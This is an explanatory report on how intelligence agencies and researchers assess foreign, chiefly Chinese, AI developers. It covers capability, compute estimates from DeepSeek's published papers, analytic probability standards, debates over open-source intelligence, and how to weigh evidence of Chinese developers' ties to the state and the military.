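# How Intelligence Agencies Assess Foreign AI, and How Governments, Companies and Researchers Share What They Know

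## What agencies want to know about foreign AI, and who finds out

Intelligence agencies gather information about other countries, some of it in secret, and turn it into judgments for their governments. For decades, the technologies they followed most closely, such as missiles and nuclear material, came from state programmes. Artificial intelligence is a newer concern, which the White House made explicit in July 2025 when *America's AI Action Plan* called for intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

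Most of the public record is about the United States watching China. Chinese developers are the closest rivals to American ones, and the US government also publishes more than other governments. Its agencies issue unclassified assessments, and congressional committees publish reports on the agencies' work. Chinese agencies presumably take a similar interest in American AI companies, but they publish nothing comparable.

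### Five questions about a foreign developer

An agency that studies a foreign AI developer needs to know how capable its models are, what chips, money and people it has, what it intends, whether its country's government or military uses its work, and what it has taken from others.

Capability is often the easiest to judge, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Once a developer posts them online, anyone, including a government laboratory, can download, run, modify and test the model. The weights do not show what the training cost or which data went into it. Testers can only send questions to a closed model through the company's own service, and they cannot test a model that the company has not released. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec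 says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that because some Chinese models are not public, the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

A developer's resources are largely its compute, the computing power it uses to train and run models. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the length of the run in seconds, times the share of that top speed reached in practice. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, running for 60 days at 40 per cent of top speed, give about 2 × 10^25 operations. An analyst who knows which chips a developer has, and how many, can therefore estimate the most compute it could use for training in a given time. This limit is a less reliable guide to the quality of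 the model, because a team with better methods gets a better model from the same compute.

Intentions are harder to assess. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators in March 2026 that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). Beijing had announced a similar goal in 2017, but a company's goals are harder to determine than a government's. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November describes the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. But a firm trying to win customers from a stronger competitor would also be likely to offer free downloads and low prices, so the behaviour alone isn't enough to determine the motive.

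State and military use raises a similar difficulty. The House report has one annex on the developer Zhipu and the People's Liberation Army's cyberspace force, and another on state support for Chinese AI firms. It also has a classified annex. Evidence that a military unit runs a company's model does not by itself show that the company works for the military, because the unit could have downloaded an open-weight model like anyone else.

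A developer may have stolen files or trade secrets, or smuggled chips, but the term that comes up most is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This lets it imitate the other model's behaviour without having the weights. The technique is legitimate and common, as *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) acknowledges, and companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

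Suspicion of theft extends beyond China. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors accused a Saudi engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to catch up with the United States. The arrest does not establish that any government sent the engineer.

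### The Chinese developers

Six companies recur in the American record. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA and two other agencies accused all six of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* noted that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind.

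- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; its R1 model took much of Washington by surprise in January 2025.
- Moonshot AI, of Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models and is by far the largest of the six.
- MiniMax, of Shanghai, makes text models as well as video and speech generators.
- StepFun, also of Shanghai, makes the Step models; its founder is a former Microsoft executive.
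- Z.AI, of Beijing, makes the GLM models. It began at Tsinghua University and used to trade as Zhipu, the name that many US documents still use.

### Why AI is an unusual target

A nuclear test shakes the ground, and a seismic station in Kazakhstan detected a Chinese one on 22 June 2020, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Training an AI model produces no such signal. A satellite can photograph the data centre and its cooling equipment, but from above a training run looks much like any other heavy use of the computers inside.

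AI work also goes on in private firms, while the agencies have historically watched governments and armies. Casey Blackburn, who led a new office for economic security and emerging technology under the Director of National Intelligence, told a conference in May 2024 that the agencies were "very short" on business acumen, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Beth Sanner, a CIA veteran, said there that they had no one who understood mergers and acquisitions. The agencies need people who can interpret a funding round, a cloud contract or a chain of subsidiaries, though officials building an office have a reason to stress what it lacks.

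Much of the evidence, however, is public. Companies publish papers and model files because they want customers, recruits and reputation. Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, wrote that DeepSeek seemed to catch many policymakers completely off guard even though some public sources had discussed its importance months earlier. If he is right, secrecy did not cause their surprise.

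The agencies also struggle to keep up with the pace of change. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, observed in *The Intelligence Edge* that the agencies take years to buy technology that commercial innovation makes obsolete in months. Their written judgments, such as which country has the best model, can also go out of date well before the next annual threat assessment.

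Finally, a model is a file, so a company whose weights leak still has its model and may not notice the leak. DeepSeek's V3 model, with 671 billion parameters, takes up roughly 700 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Nobody can count the copies of a model the way an inspector can count warheads, and the place where a model runs is a poor clue to who built it.

### From a question to a written judgment

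The US Intelligence Community consists of 18 agencies and offices. Its public guide, *How the IC Works*, describes six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Suppose the White House wants to know whether a Chinese developer could match the best American model within a year. Intelligence officials review what the agencies already know and break the question into narrower ones, such as how many advanced chips the company has, whether it is renting more abroad and when it plans its next large training run. Collectors then look for the missing information. Others translate, decrypt and sort what comes back, and analysts weigh it and write a judgment, which may reach the president in the President's Daily Brief. If the analysts find a gap, they ask for more collection and the process starts again.

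Four kinds of collection matter most for AI:

- Open-source intelligence draws on publicly or commercially available material, such as research papers, job advertisements, company filings and purchased databases.
- Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications, for instance between a company's managers and its chip suppliers.
- Human intelligence comes from people. Most of it is less furtive than the popular image: military attachés and official debriefers, who work openly, collect the larger part, according to ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*.
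- Imagery comes mainly from satellites and aircraft, and can show the size of a data centre and the progress of its construction.

Another discipline, measurement and signature intelligence, identifies objects by physical traits that sensors can record. In principle, these include the heat a data centre gives off.

### Likelihood and confidence

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, distinguished between facts, judgments and forecasts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A photograph of an airfield's runways gives something very close to fact. "It is almost certainly a military airfield" is a judgment about something knowable that the analyst does not quite know. The statement that the other country will probably lengthen the runways is a forecast. The same distinction applies to AI. It is a fact that a large new building has its own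 substation, a judgment that it houses AI chips, and a forecast that the owner will train a frontier model there next year.

US analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence signed in its current form as *Analytic Standards* (2015). For likelihood, they must choose from one of two sets of terms:

| Likelihood | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
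| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the likelihood of the event. It depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, how sound the reasoning is, and how well the analyst knows the subject. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. Someone who has no idea whether a company will release its next model might also say "even chance", but with low confidence. To keep the two apart, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They might write: "The company will probably release a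 model of this strength within a year. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on a single source and an old count of the company's chips."

The directive also requires analysts to separate reported information from their own assumptions, consider other explanations, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. It does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies have used different criteria for them.

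Analysts may not follow the likelihood scale closely. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny share used the directive's framework, and objected that it asks for impossible precision. That objection seems overstated, since "likely" covers a range of 25 percentage points. But the writer also equates "quite unlikely" with less than 30 per cent of the time, and the directive contains neither that phrase nor that cut-off, which supports the claim that analysts rarely use its framework.

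In March 2026 Gabbard said publicly that AI innovation "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, which on the official scale leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that it will not. She gave no likelihood or confidence level when she said that China is the most capable competitor in AI. These were spoken remarks and not a formal assessment, but listeners could not tell whether the ranking was based on tests of models, counts of chips or secret reporting. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the directive into law.

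### Who does the work

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 members and issues the annual threat assessment. Clayton, the current director, also leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on AI that first met in October 2026.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources and writes analysis using all kinds of intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and houses the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which works with companies to protect AI systems. Under the Senate bill, the center would run a three-year pilot scheme to pass threat information to frontier developers. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign militaries, so it is the natural agency to assess whether an army uses a company's models. Its director also manages measurement and signature intelligence.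 The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery.

Inside the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has an intelligence office that shares threat information with state and local authorities and companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also part of DHS, helps defend civilian networks. It joined the NSA and FBI in the September advisory but is not a member of the Intelligence Community.

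Neither is the Commerce Department, although it administers the export controls on chips and needs intelligence to enforce them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. In its 2025 plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to look for backdoors and other security flaws in adversaries' systems. The plan also lists CAISI, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies among the bodies that should gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

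Britain divides the work in much the same way. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) runs human sources abroad, GCHQ intercepts communications, the Security Service (MI5) counters espionage at home, and Defence Intelligence studies foreign forces. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies on protecting their systems. The Joint Intelligence Committee brings the assessments together for ministers. British analysts use their own probability scale, on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models, is part of the science and technology department, not the intelligence services.

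## Published research, policy documents and other open sources

Most of what outsiders know about how Chinese AI models work comes from documents that Chinese companies, universities and governments chose to publish. They wrote these documents for readers other than foreign analysts. A company publishes a technical paper to impress engineers, and a city announces a subsidy to attract firms. Analysts therefore have to ask what each writer wanted and what the writer had reason to leave out.

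### What each kind of document can show

Technical papers give the most detail about methods. A developer may describe a model's design, the amount of text it learned from and the chips that trained it. Engineers elsewhere try to reproduce published methods, so a developer that fabricates a method risks being found out.

Patent applications name inventors and show what a company wants to protect, but China's patent office, like most others, normally publishes them 18 months after filing. By then, newer models have replaced those that were at the frontier when the company filed.

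Job advertisements give more recent information. If a developer that has always used Nvidia chips starts looking for engineers who know CANN, Huawei's software for its own AI chips, it is probably trying to move some work onto Huawei hardware. The advertisement doesn't show whether the attempt is succeeding. Profiles in the Chinese business press can add a founder's own account of funding, hiring and chip supply, though it is likely to be self-flattering.

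Government plans are evidence of what a government intends. In its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, China's State Council also admitted weaknesses in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips. Those admissions are probably more reliable than the targets, since officials gain little by making up weaknesses.

Chinese cities publish subsidy rules, lists of winning projects and offers of "computing vouchers", which cut the cost of renting chips. These documents cover spending that national budgets leave out. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, estimated that Chinese central government funding for AI was slightly below US federal funding, but that China's total government-led funding was above that of the US federal and state governments together. Local governments and state-backed investment funds could account for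 the difference. However, a subsidy notice usually gives a ceiling, and the city may pay out much less.

### DeepSeek, document by document

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave two interviews to Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. He said the laboratory was funded by his hedge fund, hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities, and was less concerned about money than about the American ban on advanced chips. In August 2024, DeepSeek's engineers published a paper on Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a type the United States had barred from export to China in 2022. Readers of the interviews and the paper could learn how the company was funded, whom it hired and the size of one of its large stocks of chips.

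The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* followed in December 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts": its 671 billion parameters are divided into many groups, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model uses only about 37 billion of them. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, to comply with the export rules of the time. The report accounts for the chip time as follows:

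| Stage | H800 chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 |
| Later training to follow instructions | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

DeepSeek multiplied the total chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million, a figure that news outlets around the world reported a month later. It did not spend that sum, because it was not renting the chips. The report also states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

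An outsider can check the numbers against each other. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two for the model's prediction and four for the correction. V3 therefore needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An H800 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, the usual setting for training, so 2,664,000 chip-hours could have supplied at most 9.6 × 10^24. The chips therefore ran at about a third of top speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit mode, and the share of that mode's top speed is nearer a sixth. Either share is believable for a large cluster with slow links.

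Anyone can confirm the model's size because DeepSeek released the weights, but the check also depends on the number of training tokens, which nobody outside the company can count. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text as it reported, the true chip time would be about double.

DeepSeek described setting aside 20 of the processing units on every chip to manage traffic between machines. Engineers probably wouldn't go to that trouble if they had plenty of chips with faster links, so this detail supports the claim that DeepSeek did the work on H800s, though it doesn't show what other chips the company owned.

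DeepSeek's V3 report describes the model's architecture in detail but includes little about the business. DeepSeek did not name the sources of its training text or disclose how many chips it had, what its failed experiments cost or how much it spent on wages. The paper on R1, the reasoning model of January 2025, explained the training method, which rewards a model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. It did not include the chips used or the cost. DeepSeek disclosed these eight months later, in a peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* in September 2025. Training R1 used 512 H800s and cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3, and DeepSeek used A100s for preparatory experiments. DeepSeek also acknowledged there that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said it had not collected them on purpose.

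Even a paper's author list is useful. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, used a database of academic publications to look up the researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. That fits what Liang had told the Chinese press about hiring, and is better evidence than the interview.

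### Counting papers, patents and people

Studying one company this closely takes weeks, so governments and commentators often prefer to count papers, inventions or researchers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Critical Technology Tracker* ranks countries by their share of the most-cited papers, and in 2024 it ranked China first in 57 of 64 technologies. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 38,000 generative AI inventions from China between 2014 and 2023, and about 6,300 from the United States. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, identified top researchers from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47 per cent of them in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019.

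Such figures are a poor guide to which country has the better models, though people have used them to argue that China leads in AI or soon will. Ping An, an insurance company, ranked second in the UN body's list of generative AI patent owners, and neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek was in the top ten. Citation counts favour laboratories that publish, and some of the strongest have stopped publishing important details. In 2023, OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training method of GPT-4. The talent figure is based on where people took their first degree, and in the same data more of the top researchers worked in the United States than in any other country.

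Recorded Future publishes both a table of paper counts and a list of the AI developers it considers notable, so the two can be compared to test how well paper counts identify such developers. From 2021 to 2024, NeurIPS accepted 643 papers with an author from Tsinghua University, more than for any other Chinese institution. Peking University had 458, Huawei 228, Tencent's AI laboratory 197 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory 141. The companies that Recorded Future named as contributing to China's frontier language models included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, StepFun and Tencent. Of these, only Tencent also appears in the table. The table gives examples rather than a full ranking, so the others may also have published many papers, but a reader could not have identified DeepSeek from it.

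Recorded Future also notes that Tsinghua staff and graduates founded four of the best-known start-ups, among them Moonshot and Zhipu. A university's paper count may therefore be of some help in predicting which companies will exist in five years, but much less help in judging whose model is best now.

The same study measured model quality more directly, by comparing the highest Elo ratings of American and Chinese models month by month. It supplemented these with other benchmarks and the views of industry experts. In the best-known AI version of Elo, a rating system from chess, people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, A's expected probability of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time. The capability lag is then the number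 of months since the leading country first had a model as good as the other country's best today. Recorded Future estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were likely three to six months behind, and that the lag was shrinking. As a rough check, R1, released in January 2025, competed with o1, which OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier.

Rating models by votes on their answers is a better measure than counting papers, because it assesses the models themselves. But voters like fluent and agreeable answers, and only released models can be rated. An estimate from the spring of 2025 also describes models that have since been replaced several times.

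William Hannas, a former CIA officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Subcommittee* that China's lag in language models should not reassure anyone, since China can put a slightly older model to use wherever it likes and is also pursuing other routes to advanced AI. The first point seems right, and it limits how useful any single estimate of the lag can be to a government. The second is a reason to read more widely than the documents of language-model companies.

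### What the documents miss

Published information is selective even when nobody intends to mislead. By January 2025, 302 generative AI services had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes the list. The list is a good directory of developers with public products, but Recorded Future points out that the rules apply only to companies that want to reach the public, so a laboratory could build a very strong model for internal use and never appear on it.

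Since 2023 foreigners have also had less access to Chinese sources. CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic work, told foreign universities that it would cut off their access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks from April of that year. Wind, a financial data provider, and some databases of Chinese company registrations restricted foreign users at about the same time. The Wall Street Journal reported that the restrictions were partly a response to studies by American think tanks, including Hannas's centre, that used Chinese public records to describe sensitive matters such as the army's purchases of AI.

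Losing access to Chinese dissertations hurt researchers, because doctoral students often name their laboratory's equipment and sponsors and describe failed experiments, all of which company papers omit. Company registrations let a researcher follow a chain of shareholders from a start-up to a state fund. Researchers can still get some of this material through colleagues in China or from old copies. But in July 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, and people inside the country now take a greater risk by helping.

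Using the documents that remain takes both language skills and technical training. Chinese notices for computing centres commonly state capacity in "P", meaning 10^15 operations per second, and may not specify the arithmetic precision. A 1,000 P centre holds about 1,000 H100-class chips if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but well over ten thousand if it refers to the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing. An engineer who reads no Chinese would never find the notice, and a linguist could translate it perfectly but misjudge the centre's size by a factor of more than ten.

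Exaggerated claims about technology are an old problem. In 2003 Chen Jin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University unveiled Hanxin, a signal-processing chip supposedly developed in China, and won state money for it. Investigators concluded in 2006 that the work was a fraud and that Chen had passed off foreign chips as original ones. Exaggerated claims about open-weight models are easier to expose because outsiders can run the models, but this doesn't test claims about cost, users or chips. A company gains prestige by claiming to have trained a model cheaply, and it has good reason to keep quiet about chips it should not have.

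Deliberate deception of foreign analysts is harder to document. The best-known precedent is Nikita Khrushchev's boast in the late 1950s that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the Soviet Union had very few that could reach America. Many in Washington believed in a "missile gap", and according to Recorded Future, reliable figures came only in 1961, with satellite photographs. A Chinese official could similarly use a few announcements to frighten or reassure Washington about AI, and analysts would again need a different kind of evidence, from a source the official does not control.

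### The quarrel over who should read them

Hannas told a House Judiciary subcommittee in October 2023 that US efforts to monitor foreign science were "frankly pathetic" (House Judiciary Committee, *IP and Strategic Competition with China*, 2023). Hannas had managed the CIA's use of open Chinese scientific material and built a programme there to track China's acquisition of American technology. According to The Washington Times (2023), Hannas called the US efforts worse than useless because they gave the impression that someone was doing the job, and said that at times only a handful of people had seriously followed Chinese technology. China, by its own account, had more than 100,000 people working on foreign science and technology from open sources. Hannas accepted some of the blame as a former member of the agencies. The CIA and ODNI did not comment.

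The comparison is inexact because one number is the staff of a whole national network, as China describes it, and the other is one expert's impression of how many Americans do the work well. Hannas also leads a team that does similar work, which may bias his estimate. But he had run the CIA's effort, and the gap is large enough to remain after substantial correction.

Hannas proposed a National Science and Technology Analysis Center outside the Intelligence Community. Others want a full open-source agency. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024) backed a dedicated body. It was written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. As a stopgap, it suggested a new non-profit to vet data and tool vendors and handle the contracts for all the agencies, modelled on In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that the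 CIA helped to set up. It found that the existing open-source units sit inside organisations built around secrets. Their staff spend most of their time on classified work, contracts take many months, and the agencies employ many times more imagery analysts than open-source analysts.

Usher and colleagues also report that some senior officials think the existing agencies should handle open-source work, rather than a separate body. A specialist on the Chinese military at the DIA and a counterintelligence analyst at the FBI need different things from the same Chinese article, work under different legal powers, and can each compare it with secret reporting. A separate body would lose some of these advantages, and would need money and the support of both the White House and Congress. A less defensible reason is that agencies that rely on secrets tend to trust them more than public sources. Hannas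 told Congress of reports drawn almost entirely from public material, to which the writers had added a classified snippet to justify their budgets.

The case for an outside centre looks stronger for AI than for intelligence in general, because so much of the evidence is public and many of the people best able to read it, such as academics with family in China, would struggle to get a security clearance. Officials can reply that they already rely on open-source intelligence (OSINT). In 2025 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told the House that the President's Daily Brief cited open sources more often than any other kind of material, according to *OSINT Keeps Expanding. Washington Is Still Catching Up* (2026), from the intelligence newsletter Safehouse Briefing. But open sources could be heavily cited across all subjects even if hardly anyone read Chinese papers on machine learning.

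The CIA director currently manages open-source intelligence for the whole intelligence community, alongside an open-source executive at ODNI and a manager at the DIA. The House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2026 contained substantial reforms to tighten this arrangement. Defense One (2025) reported that former officials and companies selling open-source data and analysis lobbied to keep the reforms. The final law left them out.

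The committee tried again with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), introduced on 9 July. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, the bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to give Congress specific figures for agencies' spending and staffing on open-source work. It would also require a study of how AI tools could help manage collection, and it aims to increase sharing among the agencies. Safehouse Briefing adds that the bill calls for common standards and an assessment of gaps in staff, tools and access to data. It would not create an agency, and budgets and staff would stay largely where they are. The headcount may prove the most useful part, because Congress could use it to at least begin testing Hannas's complaint, although a total would not show how many of those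 people can follow a Chinese technical paper.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 20 July 2026, the last action listed by the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026). The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) had passed its own version in May by 14 votes to 3. In recent years Congress has usually attached the intelligence bill to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain, with little time left and Democrats about to take over both chambers. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses, and the open-source provisions would then need a new sponsor and a third attempt.

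## Evidence of state and military ties

Public documents are also the main evidence on whether a private AI company serves its state. American officials say that several Chinese developers do, but a phrase such as "tied to the military" can mean any of four things:

- The military uses the company's open-weight model, with or without the company's knowledge.
- The company sells to the military, so there is a contract, a payment and usually some technical support.
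- The company takes direction from the state, for instance by changing its products, research or choice of chips because officials told it to.
- The state knows what the company is doing, through inspections, demands for data or ordinary conversations with managers.

Proof of one kind of tie to a state or military is often weak evidence of another. In 2024, researchers linked to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for intelligence work. This did not show that Meta worked for the PLA. In September 2026, US agencies judged that Beijing was probably aware that Chinese developers were distilling American models. Showing that Beijing ordered the distillation would take different evidence.

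### Tenders, shareholders and laws

The PLA publishes many of its tenders. A request for proposals describes what a unit wants, and an award notice names the winner and often the price. The requests can be surprisingly frank. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that the PLA had asked for systems that recognise people by their gait, tools that recover deleted data, and technology for making and detecting deepfakes. It says the PLA was probably this open because it wanted bids from commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry.

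*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is the largest public study of the winners. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernisation. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, sorted them with language models and checked a sample by hand. Of the 1,560 winners, 338 won at least twice, and close to three-quarters of those reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. However, 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

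An award notice is good evidence of a sale because it names both parties. But most of the sales were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The "AI-related" category was also broad, ranging from language models to driverless vehicles and virtual-reality equipment. The data leave out secret contracts, and McFaul and colleagues note that a company that wins a public tender may then receive work by private invitation, so a company's absence from the notices is weak evidence that it made no sales.

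Company registries show who owns a business. Exovera's *DeepSeek* (2025), a profile drawn from Chinese records, found that Liang Wenfeng held 1 per cent of DeepSeek directly and that a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held the other 99 per cent. Liang owned 50.1 per cent of the partnership, which brought his stake in DeepSeek to 50.6 per cent (1 + 0.99 × 50.1). He held more through a share in the partnership's other main investor. None of the direct shareholders that Exovera named was a state body.

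The registry recorded four employees with social insurance, although Exovera put the number of researchers at 139. Most of the researchers were presumably on the payroll of an affiliated company.

A small shareholding can also carry a lot of influence, so an analyst who looks only for majority stakes can miss state ties. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

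Joint laboratories and co-authored papers show collaboration, and the choice of partner matters. The Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities close to the arms industry, were among the top winners in McFaul and colleagues' data, so a company that runs a joint laboratory with one of them deserves closer scrutiny. But staff at Microsoft's Beijing research laboratory co-wrote AI papers with academics from a PLA university in 2018, so co-authorship alone doesn't show that a company serves the military.

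Talent programmes are better evidence of what the state wants than of what a company does. Andrew Lohn of CSET told a congressional commission in April 2026 that Beijing had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to move to China, through recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program or through pressure (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). An award on a researcher's CV shows that the state paid to bring that person home, but it is weak evidence of the work they do for a private employer several years later.

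The most common argument that the state controls Chinese developers is legal. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Chinese officials say that other articles protect companies' rights, but it is hard to imagine a company refusing a direct request and winning in court. The law is evidence of what the state could find out, but because it applies to every company in China, it doesn't show whether a particular developer hands over data every week or has never been contacted by the security services.

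In Russia, state ownership and direction are easier to establish. The state owns just over half of Sberbank, which makes the GigaChat models, and at the start of 2025 the Kremlin published Vladimir Putin's order that the government and the bank develop cooperation with China on AI. Yandex, the other leading developer, passed from a Dutch parent company to Russian investors in 2024, in a sale that needed the government's approval. Military sales are harder to trace, because since 2022 Russia has let many companies under sanctions withhold their purchasing records. Yandex has also used the weights of Alibaba's Qwen as the starting point for training one of its models, but this isn't evidence that Alibaba serves Russia, just as the PLA's use of Llama isn't evidence that Meta serves the PLA.

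### The case against DeepSeek

The House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025. Much of its evidence of state ties concerned the company's location and connections. DeepSeek is based in a subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied under a professor whose research included drone swarms, and the committee described ties to Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute. Many successful technology companies in Hangzhou probably have similar connections, and none of these shows that anyone gave DeepSeek orders.

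The chatbot's censorship was better evidence of state direction. The committee cited a test in which DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on 85 per cent of politically sensitive topics. Anyone can repeat such a test. But Chinese rules require all public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", so the state directs DeepSeek's competitors in the same way.

The committee cited code on DeepSeek's login page that connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, as evidence of what the state can learn from DeepSeek. It conceded that the extent of any data transmission was unconfirmed, but a few lines later it treated the code as conclusive. DeepSeek's privacy policy is stronger evidence, because the company states there that it stores users' data in China, where the security services can demand it. The committee's other two main findings were about distillation and chips, and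 it did not accuse DeepSeek of selling anything to the PLA.

That accusation came two months later, from a senior State Department official who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this went beyond letting them download its models. According to the Reuters story, which ran as NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official also said that:

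- DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions.
- Procurement records of the PLA and its affiliates referred to the company more than 150 times.
- DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus.

If true, this would establish sales, or at least services, and a flow of information to the state. But the State Department did not publish the records, and Reuters could not verify them. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices. The number of references is also a poor guide to the company's ties, because a notice asking a supplier to install DeepSeek's free model mentions the company just as a contract with DeepSeek would.

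Independent researchers Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months in which the PLA explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The platform they searched posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. The most prominent, 100 Trust, is from Shanxi province and sells AI hardware built mainly on Huawei processors. Its contracts are sales by 100 Trust, not by DeepSeek. Reuters' own count, reported by Taiwan News (2025), was about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations that year.

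The three counts are not comparable, because the official included the wider defence industry and counted references rather than tenders. All three indicate that the PLA wants to use the model. Only someone with the records could check whether any of the official's 150 references is to a contract with DeepSeek itself.

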